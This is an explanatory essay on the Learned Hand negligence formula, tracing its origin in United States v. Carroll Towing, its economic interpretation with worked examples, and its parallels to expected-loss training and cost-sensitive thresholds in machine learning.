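# The Learned Hand negligence formula and expected-loss training

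## What is the Hand formula, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The Hand formula is a test for negligence in American law. It says a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, stated it in 1947 in a dispute over a barge that had sunk in New York Harbor. Engineers make a similar calculation when they train a machine-learning model to minimize its average error over many examples. Both calculations weigh a harm by its size times how often it happens, and both have problems when the harm is very rare, enormous and irreversible.

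The formula belongs to tort law, the part of the law that decides when someone who has harmed another person must pay for it, contracts and crimes aside. In the United States the starting point is that nobody pays. Harms "lie where they fall", a phrase that Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, takes from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, and the injured person bears the cost unless a claim succeeds. The most common claim is negligence, which means a failure to take the care that the law expects. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to establish four elements:

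- **Duty:** the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take care.
- **Breach:** the defendant did not take reasonable care.
- **Causation:** that failure caused the plaintiff's injury.
- **Harm:** the plaintiff really did suffer an injury.

The Hand formula concerns only breach, which juries usually decide, and not duty, which judges usually decide. A company that skips a cheap precaution owes nothing if nobody is hurt or if the omission made no difference to the accident. Even after a finding of negligence, who pays what depends on the liability rule in force, as Feldman and Kim (2005) point out in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*.

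The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. A court applying strict liability does not need the Hand formula, because it does not have to decide whether the defendant took enough care.

### The sinking of the *Anna C*

On January 4, 1944, the covered barge *Anna C* was moored at the end of Pier 52, on the Manhattan side of the Hudson. Conners Marine Company owned the barge, the Pennsylvania Railroad had chartered it, and the flour on board belonged to the United States government. The charter included a bargee, an attendant who lived aboard and worked from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Five more barges were tied to the *Anna C* in a row extending into the river, so its lines to the pier held all six.

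A tug, the *Carroll*, arrived to pull a barge out from the next pier north, but a line between the two rows of barges was in the way. There was a strong north wind, and before throwing off the line, the tug's captain sent a deckhand and a harbormaster to make sure that the row at Pier 52 was secure. The harbormaster worked for the Grace Line, which had chartered the tug. The two men readjusted the mooring lines to their satisfaction, threw off the line between the rows and went back aboard. The tug had moved about seventy-five feet when the *Anna C*'s lines to the pier gave out. All six barges went downriver together until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. At about 2:15, the *Anna C* tipped over, dumped its flour and sank.

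*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an opinion Hand wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, concerned a barge that sank. Two tugs that came to help had pumps, and Hand was satisfied that they could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had told them it was leaking. Nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon, twenty-one hours before the barges broke away, and the court concluded that he had made up his explanation for being away.

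The trial judge held both Carroll Towing, which owned the tug and employed the deckhand, and the Grace Line responsible for the bad mooring, and the appeals court agreed. Both companies wanted Conners Marine, the barge's owner, to bear part of its own loss, arguing that its employee should have been aboard. The trial judge had found no negligence in the employee's absence, according to Kelley (2001) in *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law*. The Hand formula therefore comes from a dispute over whether a barge owner had been careless with its own barge.

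Hand first divided the damage into two parts. A bargee could not have stopped the breakaway, because the harbormaster and the deckhand would have ignored any protest from him. The two companies therefore remained liable for the damage done by the propeller (the "collision damages"). But a bargee doing his job would have gone below, found the hole and called for help. Liability for the losses from the sinking (the "sinking damages") therefore depended on whether Conners was careless to leave the barge unattended.

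The thirteen earlier cases Hand reviewed were inconsistent. By Kelley's count, the absence of a bargee or captain amounted to negligence in seven and led to no liability in six. One boat's owner lost because its bargee had gone ashore for breakfast while dockworkers were casting off lines. Another boat's owner was not blamed, although its bargee had been away on his own business from nine in the morning until half past one.

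Hand gave up on finding a general rule about bargees and set out what any such rule would have to depend on. There were three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). "Possibly", he wrote, algebra would help to bring the idea out, and he put it like this: "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P". In symbols, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

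B < PL.

Hand applied the formula without assigning numbers to its terms. He noted that the danger is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbor where tugs keep shifting the barges about. But he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since the man has to go ashore sometimes. In the short days of a wartime January, with tugs hurriedly moving barges in and out, it was foreseeable that somebody would do the work badly. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. Hand left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

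Admiralty law at the time divided damages equally among the parties at fault, so Conners, the Grace Line and Carroll Towing each bore a third of the sinking damages. In a follow-up ruling, also titled *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit let Carroll Towing set off a third of the cargo claims against Conners too, subject to any legal limit on Conners's liability.

The formula fits its own case rather badly. Hand defined P as the chance that the barge breaks away, but by his own account the bargee's presence would not have changed that chance. His presence could have changed the chance that a barge with a hole in it would sink. The formula also doesn't explain why Hand allowed the bargee to be absent with a good excuse. Kelley takes up an objection by the legal scholar Richard Epstein that keeping a bargee aboard through all working hours costs the owner about the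 same as keeping one aboard except when he has a good excuse, so the excuse should hardly affect B. The excuse doesn't affect the danger either, since a holed barge sinks just as fast whatever the reason for the bargee's absence. Kelley's explanation is that Hand was deferring to what the harbor accepted as good practice rather than weighing costs against risks.

### Where the idea came from

Hand had listed the same three factors, without assigning them letters, in *Conway v. O'Brien*, a 1940 car accident case. Kelley traces them to the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute approved in 1934. Under the *Restatement*, courts were to weigh the size of a risk against the usefulness of the conduct. The *Restatement* seems to have drawn on a 1915 article by the law professor Henry Terry. Economists later read the formula as a way to minimise the combined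 cost of accidents and precautions, though some scholars doubt that Hand meant this.

Hand had already compared the cost of a precaution with the protection it gives in an earlier case about radios. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after hearing a fairly mild forecast by radio that morning. The evening broadcast forecast worse weather, and the captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like that. He didn't hear one because the only receivers on the two tugs were the captains' own sets, and neither was working.

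In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held that tug owners could not excuse their failure to supply radios by showing that most other owners did not supply them either. A receiver cost little, was reasonably dependable if someone maintained it, and gave great protection to barges that could not outrun the weather. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He still gave custom some weight. Fifteen years later, in *Carroll Towing*, he thought it might well settle whether a bargee could sleep ashore.

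### A barge with numbers

Suppose a barge and cargo worth $400,000 lie in a busy harbor for a year. The owner can leave the barge unattended, hire a daytime attendant, or hire attendants around the clock. The figures are invented, but the method follows the one that *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) teaches law students.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of sinking | Probability × loss | Reduction in that product |
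|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $8,000 | – |
| Daytime attendant | $4,500 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Attendants day and night | $12,000 | 0.25% | $1,000 | $7,000 |

An owner who hires nobody is negligent, because spending $4,500 on daytime cover would have reduced the expected loss by $6,000. An owner who hires only for the daytime is not negligent, because night cover would cost another $7,500 and reduce the expected loss by only another $1,000.

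The last column matters because few precautions remove a risk entirely. If the daytime attendant cost $7,000 and saved only $6,000, the owner could do without one and not be negligent under the formula. A careless reader of B < PL might find negligence by comparing the $7,000 with the full $8,000. Pandya also includes in B any profit the owner gives up by taking the precaution, as well as its price.

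If the same barge were in a quiet creek where the chance of sinking is 0.4%, the expected loss would be $1,600. An attendant could save at most that much, so the owner may leave the barge unattended. If it sinks and the cargo belonged to someone else, the cargo owner recovers nothing in negligence, because the test uses the risk as it stood before the accident. Under strict liability, the barge owner would pay for the cargo.

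Whether someone is negligent can also depend on what other people have done. Feldman and Kim give an example with a 10% chance of a $1,000 accident. The injurer could prevent it for $60, and the victim could halve the chance for $40. If neither does anything, both are negligent, because the injurer could have spent $60 to avoid an expected loss of $100, and the victim could have spent $40 to reduce that loss by $50. But if the victim has already spent the $40, the injurer's $60 would avoid an expected loss of only $50, so the injurer is not negligent for doing nothing.

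### Averages and worst cases

PL is the simplest kind of expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a barge has a 1% chance each year of a $400,000 sinking and a 10% chance of an $8,000 scrape, its expected loss is $4,000 plus $800, or $4,800 a year. Someone who owned a great many such barges would lose about that much per barge each year, on average.

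That makes the Hand formula an average-case standard: it judges a system by its performance averaged over the situations it is likely to meet. A worst-case standard instead judges the system by its worst performance over a stated set of situations. For example, "No barge may break loose in any wind up to fifty knots" is a worst-case standard, and it applies equally whether a fifty-knot wind comes every week or once in a century.

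Computer scientists consider both average and worst-case performance. Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, needs on the order of n² steps for the worst possible list of n items, or about a trillion steps for a million items. A typical list of that length takes only a few tens of millions, which programmers are happy with. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) cites Quicksort as a case where good average performance is enough, then argues that the same tolerance makes little sense for highly capable AI systems, where one failure could be catastrophic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise warns that excellent averages can hide a few extreme errors. Both arguments depend on how much harm a failure would do, since a slow sort only wastes time and can be run again.

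Training a machine-learning model is, in its usual form, an average-case affair. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into a prediction such as a label. A loss function scores each prediction against the right answer; for numerical predictions the score is often the square of the difference. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the "risk" of a predictor as its expected loss over a whole population of cases. Nobody knows the true probabilities of all those cases, so, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) explains, engineers work with a sample of m examples and look for the function h that makes the average loss over the sample as small as possible:

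$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{loss}(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here x_i is the i-th input and y_i is its correct answer. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) reviews the field's textbooks and finds that expected loss is pervasive in theory and practice. In an average like this, a loss of 500 on one example in a thousand adds as much as a loss of 0.5 on every example.

A barge owner can accept letting a low probability offset a large loss, because barges sink now and then, the losses are limited, and someone can usually pay for them. For harms without these features, it is much less obvious that a small enough probability makes up for any size of loss. This raises the question of when it is right to judge safety by a probability-weighted average.

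## Why would minimising total cost lead to the Hand formula?

Economists defend weighing a harm by its probability on the grounds that people already do this with their own property. *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard teaching essay, gives the example of a house whose chimney has a 1% chance of throwing a spark that does $10,000 of damage to the roof. The expected loss is $100, so the homeowner will buy a spark catcher for $80 but not for $200, without a court having to intervene. If the wind carries the sparks to the neighbor's roof instead, the $80 device is still worth buying for the two households taken together. But the homeowner would pay for it and only the neighbor would benefit, so the homeowner doesn't buy it. On the economic view, negligence law exists to make the homeowner treat the neighbor's expected loss as his own.

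Suppose a precaution costs B and removes the whole risk. The two households together pay B if the precaution is taken and lose PL on average if it isn't. Leaving it out therefore makes them worse off overall exactly when B < PL, which is Hand's formula.

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, made this reading famous in his 1972 article *A Theory of Negligence*, according to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*. That paper objects on moral grounds to summing costs across different people. Posner was trying to explain the law as well as recommend a policy. *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (Grady, 1983) describes this tradition's hypothesis that tort rules are designed to minimize the combined cost of precautions and injuries. Landes and Posner defended a version of it at book length in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987).

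The mathematics came from Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), which *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* describes as the first formal economic model of torts. Grady notes that Landes and Posner later replaced Posner's original account of breach with Brown's. The model shows what would happen if courts applied a cost-minimizing standard, and it can be right about that even if real courts don't apply one.

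### The cheapest level of care

Hand asked a yes-or-no question about whether an attendant should have been aboard. The models that followed Brown's usually treat care as a quantity, as Feldman and Kim explain. Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident when someone spends that amount, and L the loss if the accident happens. The total expected cost is

$$C(x) = x + p(x)L.$$

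Spending more makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total therefore falls at first, while a dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, and rises later. The lowest point, x*, is where the slope is zero:

$$1 + p'(x^*)L = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad -p'(x^*)L = 1.$$

p′ is the rate at which the probability changes as spending on care rises. It is negative, so −p′(x*)L is the expected loss that one more dollar would prevent. At the optimum, this equals one dollar.

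Suppose a fire in a timber yard would do $4,000 of damage to the house next door. If the owner spends x dollars a month clearing away sawdust, the monthly chance of a fire is 10/(100 + x). With no clearing, the chance is 10% and the expected loss is $400. The total cost is x + 40,000/(100 + x), and its slope is zero when (100 + x)² = 40,000, so x is $100. There, the chance of fire is 5%, the expected loss is $200, and the total cost is $300. The hundredth dollar reduces the expected loss by about $1.005 and the next one by about $0.995, so the owner should stop at $100.

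In this version of the Hand formula, B is the cost of the next bit of care, and PL is the expected loss it would prevent. Below x*, the next dollar spent on care prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, so leaving it out is negligent, while above x* it prevents less than a dollar. Feldman and Kim show that the Hand rule then finds an injurer negligent if and only if he spent less than x*.

### One guard or two

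Many precautions can be bought only in whole units. Suppose the yard's owner can protect against fire only by hiring guards, who cost $100 a month each.

| Guards | Cost of guards | Chance of fire | Expected loss | Total cost | Saved by the last guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $400 | $400 | – |
| 1 | $100 | 6% | $240 | $340 | $160 |
| 2 | $200 | 4% | $160 | $360 | $80 |
| 3 | $300 | 3% | $120 | $420 | $40 |

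The total cost is lowest with one guard. A second guard costs $100 and reduces the expected loss by $80, so hiring him raises the total cost from $340 to $360. After a fire, the neighbor's lawyer might argue that the owner should have had two guards, because together they cost $200 and reduce the expected loss by $240. Those figures are correct, but $160 of that reduction comes from the first guard.

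The same step-by-step comparison, which economists call marginal, ruled out night attendants for the barge. An all-or-nothing comparison can make a second precaution seem justified even when it costs more than it saves, because the first one saves so much.

The marginal comparison can also go wrong if precautions help each other. Pandya gives the example of a railroad whose trains cause an average of $100,000 of crop fire damage a year. Spark arresters would cost $50,000 and prevent $40,000 of that loss. A water tank for putting out fires would cost $15,000 and prevent $12,500. Neither is worth buying alone, but together they cost $65,000 and prevent $89,500. The railroad's total cost is $100,000 if it does nothing and $75,500 if it buys both. Someone who considered the precautions one at a time would reject each and never find the cheaper arrangement. Going one step at a time reliably finds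 the lowest total cost only when each step helps less than the last.

### Why a selfish owner would hire the guard

Suppose a court knows everything in the guard table and sets the standard of due care at one guard. The owner cares only about money.

If he hires nobody, he is negligent and has to pay for any fire, which costs him $400 a month on average. If he hires one guard, he pays only $100, because he has taken due care and the neighbor must bear the cost of any fire that still happens. He stops at one guard because a second would cost another $100 and he is already free of liability.

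The economist Steven Shavell gives the general proof, which he credits to Brown, in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Suppose the court sets due care at x*. An injurer will not spend more than x*, because x* already frees him from liability. If he spends a smaller amount x, he is liable, and his expected cost is x + p(x)L. That can't be lower than x* + p(x*)L, because x* minimises this sum. But if he takes due care he pays only x*, which is less than x* + p(x*)L, so he spends x*.

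This assumes that a negligent owner pays for every fire. Under a narrower rule that Grady also considers, he pays only for harm that due care would have prevented. Hand did something similar when he separated the collision damage from the sinking damage. Under the narrower rule, an owner with no guard would pay $160 a month on average, because the first guard would have prevented that much harm. This is still more than the $100 the guard costs, so he hires the guard under either rule.

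The choice of rule matters more when the court makes a mistake. Suppose the court accepts the lawyer's argument for two guards. If a negligent owner pays for every fire, keeping one guard would cost him $100 in wages and $240 in expected damages. Two guards cost only $200, so he hires the second, even though that guard costs more than the damage he prevents. Under the narrower rule, an owner with one guard pays only for the fires that the second would have prevented, which average $80. His total is then $180, so he keeps one guard despite the court's mistake.

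Doubt about the standard can have the same effect as a mistake. Suppose the owner must pay for every fire when he is negligent. If he thinks there is an even chance that the court will require two guards, hiring only one costs him $220 on average, so he would hire the second to be safe. Grady argues that the conventional economic rules do not minimize cost when people are uncertain, and therefore proposes a different rule.

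Victims can often take precautions too, and a negligence rule gives them a reason to, since they bear their own losses whenever the injurer has been careful. In the standard model, each side is expected to take the precautions that would be best if the other side behaved efficiently. In Feldman and Kim's example of the $1,000 accident, the cheapest arrangement is for the injurer to spend $60 on prevention and the victim nothing. So in this model, unlike in the earlier calculation, an injurer who does nothing is negligent even if the victim has already spent $40 to halve the risk.

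In the model, everybody takes due care, so no court ever finds anyone negligent. Real people do lose negligence cases, partly because they and the courts make mistakes. Courts also generally require the care of an ordinary reasonable person, and some people fall short because they find that much care unusually burdensome.

### Strict liability and the amount of activity

Under strict liability the owner pays for every fire, however many guards he has. His expected cost is the total cost in the table, which is $400, $340, $360 or $420, so he again hires one guard. He is minimizing x + p(x)L directly, and the court doesn't need to work out the right number of guards.

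The owner takes the same care under both rules but pays more under strict liability. With one guard, a month's business costs him $100 under negligence and $340 under strict liability. The $240 difference is the expected fire damage that remains with a guard, which the neighbor bears under negligence.

That difference affects how often people do risky things. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes the level of care, such as how carefully someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never pays for hitting a pedestrian, so he may go for a drive on a whim even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay. Businesses raise their prices to cover those damages.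 Taxi fares, for example, rise to cover expected injuries to pedestrians, so passengers take fewer rides.

In symbols, let z be the number of times someone does the activity and b(z) the benefit he gets from it. Society does best when b(z) − z(x + p(x)L) is as large as possible. If each repetition is worth less to him than the one before, he should stop when

$$b'(z) = x^* + p(x^*)L.$$

Under strict liability he stops there. Under negligence he pays only for care, so he continues until b′(z) = x*, which is too far. The excess matters more when p(x*)L is larger, that is, when an activity remains dangerous even when done carefully.

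Suppose the timber yard can open for up to three months a year, and before paying for guards the owner earns $600 in the first month, $400 in the second and $170 in the third. Under negligence he opens for all three, since even the third month leaves him $70 after paying the guard. But that month also costs the neighbor $240 in expected damage, so together they are $170 worse off. Under strict liability the owner would close after two months.

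Shavell also shows that when negligence is the only tool available, the best standard of care is generally higher than x*. If the court demanded two guards, the owner would close for the third month, because $170 would not cover their wages. The two neighbors together would gain $280 over the year, compared with $150 if the yard had one guard and stayed open for three months. Requiring the second guard is an improvement even though he fails the Hand test, because his wages make the third month unprofitable. Hiring one guard and opening for only two months would be better still, with a gain of $320.

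*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* also argues that even if courts apply the Hand formula perfectly, it leaves third parties bearing the risks that aren't worth preventing, which leads to too much risky activity. People could often avoid the resulting accidents, which lawyers call "unavoidable", by doing less of the activity. In principle a court could ask whether a particular trip was worth making, but courts rarely do, largely because they can't tell how much of an activity would be best.

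Strict liability can leave victims with too little reason to avoid accidents. If a railroad must pay for any animal its trains hit, for example, a farmer has less reason to keep his livestock away from the tracks. The law can deal with this by refusing compensation to careless victims, a defense called contributory negligence. But a pedestrian who crosses the road carefully would still be compensated for every accident, so he would have no reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, because that would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when it matters more to limit the injurer's activity, and negligence is better when it matters more to limit the victim's. Adding a tax on the injurer's activity to a negligence rule could correct both activity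 levels.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the court knows how the probability of harm changes with care. Small errors in these probabilities can change whether a precaution is worth taking. If a second guard reduced the chance of fire from 6% to 3%, instead of to 4%, he would reduce the expected loss by $120 and be worth hiring. Few courts could distinguish those two cases using evidence from a single fire. The size of the actual damage can also mislead courts. In the chimney example, a court that looked only at the $10,000 of damage to the neighbor's roof might blame the homeowner for omitting a precaution that cost $9,999, although the expected loss was only $100.

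Courts must also be able to observe the care people take. Nobody can show afterwards how often a driver checked the rear-view mirror. As Shavell points out, a negligence standard therefore can't include checking the mirror, so the driver has too little reason to do it. Under strict liability he has a reason to check even if nobody can see him, because he pays if he hits someone.

The harm must have a price, and the injurer must expect to pay it. Money can repair a roof, but it can't compensate someone for his own death. The injurer also won't pay if he is too poor or if the victims don't sue. The Harvard essay describes a factory whose pollution costs 100 people downstream $10 each. A $750 filter would prevent the whole $1,000 loss. If only 60 of them can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600, so it doesn't install the filter.

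Finally, the simple model assumes that people are risk neutral, so they regard a 10% chance of losing $4,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $400. Most homeowners dislike risk, which is why they buy insurance. Shavell shows that in the ideal arrangement people who dislike risk would bear none of it, and the right level of care would still be x*. His calculation balances society's resources on average, which he justifies by assuming a large population with independent accident risks. A thousand separate timber yards with one guard each would have about sixty fires a month, and an insurer could cover them by collecting roughly $240 from each yard. If instead all the yards could burn only together, with a 6% chance each month, the expected loss would still be $240 a yard. But the insurer would owe nothing in most months and $4 million in the others, when no unburned yards would be left to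 help pay.

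## How far is training a model the same calculation?

The timber yard's owner could find his cheapest level of care because he knew how the chance of fire depended on his spending. A developer training a machine-learning model has only a sample of examples to go on. The average loss over that sample, which training minimizes, is the empirical risk. The expected loss over all the cases the model could meet is its true risk:

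$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\text{loss}(h(x), y)\right]$$

Here P (not Hand's P) is the probability distribution that real pairs of input x and correct answer y follow. The developer wants a low true risk, but *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that nobody can calculate it. The usual justification for relying on the sample, given in *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026), is that the sample's average loss approaches the true risk as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers.

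A model's empirical risk, which is its average loss on the training examples, can still differ greatly from its expected risk. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes a program that memorizes the answer to every training example and guesses on everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but it is useless on new examples. Developers therefore hold some examples back, using one batch to choose between candidate models and another to test the one they choose.

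The same paper gives a bound on the gap for a model fixed before anyone looked at the data. With 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the error rate in the sample is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The guarantee is weaker for a model chosen in training because it did well on those same examples. A court estimating how often barges break loose usually has far less evidence.

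### One step of training

Training changes a model's parameters a little at a time. For each parameter, a computer works out how fast the average loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{R}(w_{\text{old}})$$

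The w stands for the parameters, $\hat{R}$ for the empirical risk, ∇ for the gradient and η for the size of the step.

Suppose a model predicts a barge's repair bill, in thousands of dollars, by multiplying the number of holes by a single parameter w. If w is 3, the prediction for a barge with two holes is $6,000. The real bill was $10,000, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2, or −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 3 to 3.8. The prediction becomes $7,600, and the loss falls to 5.76.

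Large models have billions of parameters, and a method called backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss for all of them together. To save time, developers usually calculate each step from a small random batch of examples. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) analyze this technique.

The timber yard's owner could have reached his $100 in the same way, by spending a little more whenever the next dollar prevented more than a dollar of damage. In both settings, small steps can miss a better option. The railroad that considered spark arresters and a water tank separately would have bought neither, although the two together were worth buying. Training a neural network can stop where no small change helps but a large one would. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* treats finding the lowest possible loss for such a network as intractable,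 and developers settle for an approximate answer.

### The Hand formula as a threshold

The closest match with Hand's test comes after training, when software must act on a probability it has estimated. Suppose a bank's software checks card payments for fraud. It can have a clerk phone the customer, which costs $2 and always stops a fraud, or let the payment through. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the customer loses $1,000.

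*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general method for such choices. The designer writes down the cost of each action in each possible situation, and the software picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

| | Payment is genuine | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk phones the customer | B = $2 | B = $2 |
| Payment goes through | $0 | L = $1,000 |

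If the probability of fraud is p, phoning costs B, and letting the payment through costs pL on average. Phoning is therefore cheaper when

$$B < pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{L}.$$

With these figures, the call is worth making only if the chance of fraud is above 2/1,000, or 0.2%. A payment with a 0.1% chance of fraud carries an expected loss of $1, which is less than the $2 cost of the call. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $5, which is more than the call costs.

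The first inequality is the Hand formula. The method is Elkan's, but he was writing about software, not negligence, so putting Hand's B and L into his table is a small inference.

Ordinary training can produce a very different threshold. A classifier trained only to be right as often as possible flags a payment when fraud is more likely than not. It would let through a payment with a 40% chance of fraud, at an expected loss of $400, to save a $2 phone call. Elkan describes two ways to correct this. The developer can reweight the training data, here by counting each genuine payment only 1/499 as much, or can train on the data as they are, have the model estimate p, and apply the threshold afterwards. Elkan recommends the second because he found that reweighting had little effect on the standard methods he examined. The second method also keeps the probability of harm separate from its cost,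 as Hand's formula does.

The two entries in the table's top row have to be equal. Elkan makes the same point about a bank that refuses a loan, which has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Some versions of the method instead count a precaution as free if it turns out to have been necessary. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in that case as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This hardly matters for the $2 call, since 2/1,002 is still about 0.2%. But if the check cost $500, the threshold would be 33% instead of 50%. Hand's formula includes the precaution's cost either way, since the bargee is paid whether or not the barge springs a leak.

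Weather forecasters use the same rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, cites work from 1952 and 1977 for the principle that someone should prepare for bad weather whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies the rule to heavy rain, using the share of parallel forecasts in which the rain exceeds a given rate as the probability. It then scores the forecasts by how much money they could save, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is the best anyone could do knowing only how often such rain falls.

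That score depends only on the ratio of cost to loss, not on the absolute size of the loss. The threshold is 0.2% both for a $2 precaution against a $1,000 loss and for a $2 million precaution against a $1 billion loss.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events scored at 1% happen about 1% of the time. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes this requirement for cost-based thresholds. Many classifiers rank cases correctly but aren't calibrated. If the bank's software gives a score of 0.1% to payments that are fraudulent 0.5% of the time, it will skip calls that are worth making, even though its threshold is right.

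Like the barge's daytime attendant, a phone call may only reduce the risk. If it lowers the chance of a loss from p₀ to p₁, the software should ask for one when

$$(p_0 - p_1)L > B.$$

The $2 call is worth making only if it lowers the chance of fraud by more than 0.2 percentage points. A call that lowers it from 0.5% to 0.4% saves $1 on average, while one that lowers it to 0.1% saves $4. If calls stop half of all frauds, whatever the payment, the threshold doubles to 0.4%. The software now needs two probabilities for each payment, one with the call and one without. These are harder to learn because the bank's records show the outcome with a call or without one, but never both for the same payment.

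### Harm as one term in the loss

A developer can also put harm into the training itself, by adding a penalty to the loss for doing the task badly. Let s be how cautious the model is, T(s) its task loss and H(s) the harm it can be expected to do. The developer chooses a weight λ and minimizes

$$T(s) + \lambda H(s).$$

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so

$$T'(s) = -\lambda H'(s).$$

At the training optimum, a little more caution increases the task loss T by exactly as much as it reduces the weighted harm λH. Similarly, at the legal optimum, the next dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected loss. If T is the cost of care in dollars, H is the probability of an accident and λ is the loss L, the two conditions are identical. This result comes from applying calculus to the two formulas, not from studying a real model.

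Suppose a chatbot that answers medical questions has a caution level s between 0 and 1. More caution makes it less useful, so let the loss of usefulness be T(s) = s². More caution also makes it less dangerous, so let the danger be H(s) = (1 − s)².

| Weight on harm (λ) | Caution after training | Task loss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

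With a weight of 4 on harm, training stops at a caution level of 0.8, where a little more caution would reduce usefulness and weighted harm at the same rate, 1.6.

Much of language-model training uses a loss with no separate term for harm. The models learn by predicting the next word in a document, as Atkinson and Morrison (2024) explain to legal readers in *Unsettled Law*. The loss at that stage depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A drug-dose mistake that would poison a patient may therefore increase the loss no more than a mistaken adjective would.

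### What a court does differently

In *On the path to AI*, Grant and Wischik (2020) start from Holmes's view that law consists of predictions drawn from experience, and argue that computing has made a similar move from logic to patterns in data. Their analogy concerns how judges and models use past cases, whereas the match between the Hand formula and training concerns how each weighs costs. That match is inferred from the mathematics, as are the differences that follow, except those attributed to a named writer.

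A court looks at one precaution that the defendant left out, whereas training adjusts all of a model's behavior together, so an improvement in one place can offset a deterioration in another. If a change makes a chatbot slightly better at a million homework questions and much worse at a few questions about medicines, the average loss may well fall. Negligence law doesn't allow this offsetting. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't defend himself by pointing to ten years of careful driving. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, makes the related point that the law's reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text at the wheel. Rane also argues that AI researchers count mistakes but give too little attention to the kind of mistakes.

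Training also calculates loss from what happened, not from what was foreseeable. Suppose the bank's software correctly lets through a payment with a 0.1% chance of fraud, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. That example adds the full $1,000 to the loss. Over many such payments, fraud costs an average of $1 each, so letting them through still gives the lowest average loss. In this respect training is closer to strict liability than to negligence, because every harm counts, however sensible the choice that led to it. A negligence court usually considers a single bad outcome and has to work out how likely it looked beforehand.

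How much a defendant has to foresee depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Rane recalls a 1949 case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, in which a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A gasoline-soaked rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater, ran back and set off an explosion. The company was liable although nobody could have predicted the rat, because a gasoline explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident. Rane reasons that since developers know their models sometimes behave erratically, erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is less confident, and expects that negligence will be difficult to prove when AI agents cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. Rane's argument answers the objection that nobody could have known, but "the model may do something strange" doesn't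 give a figure for P or identify a precaution whose cost a court could compare with the risk.

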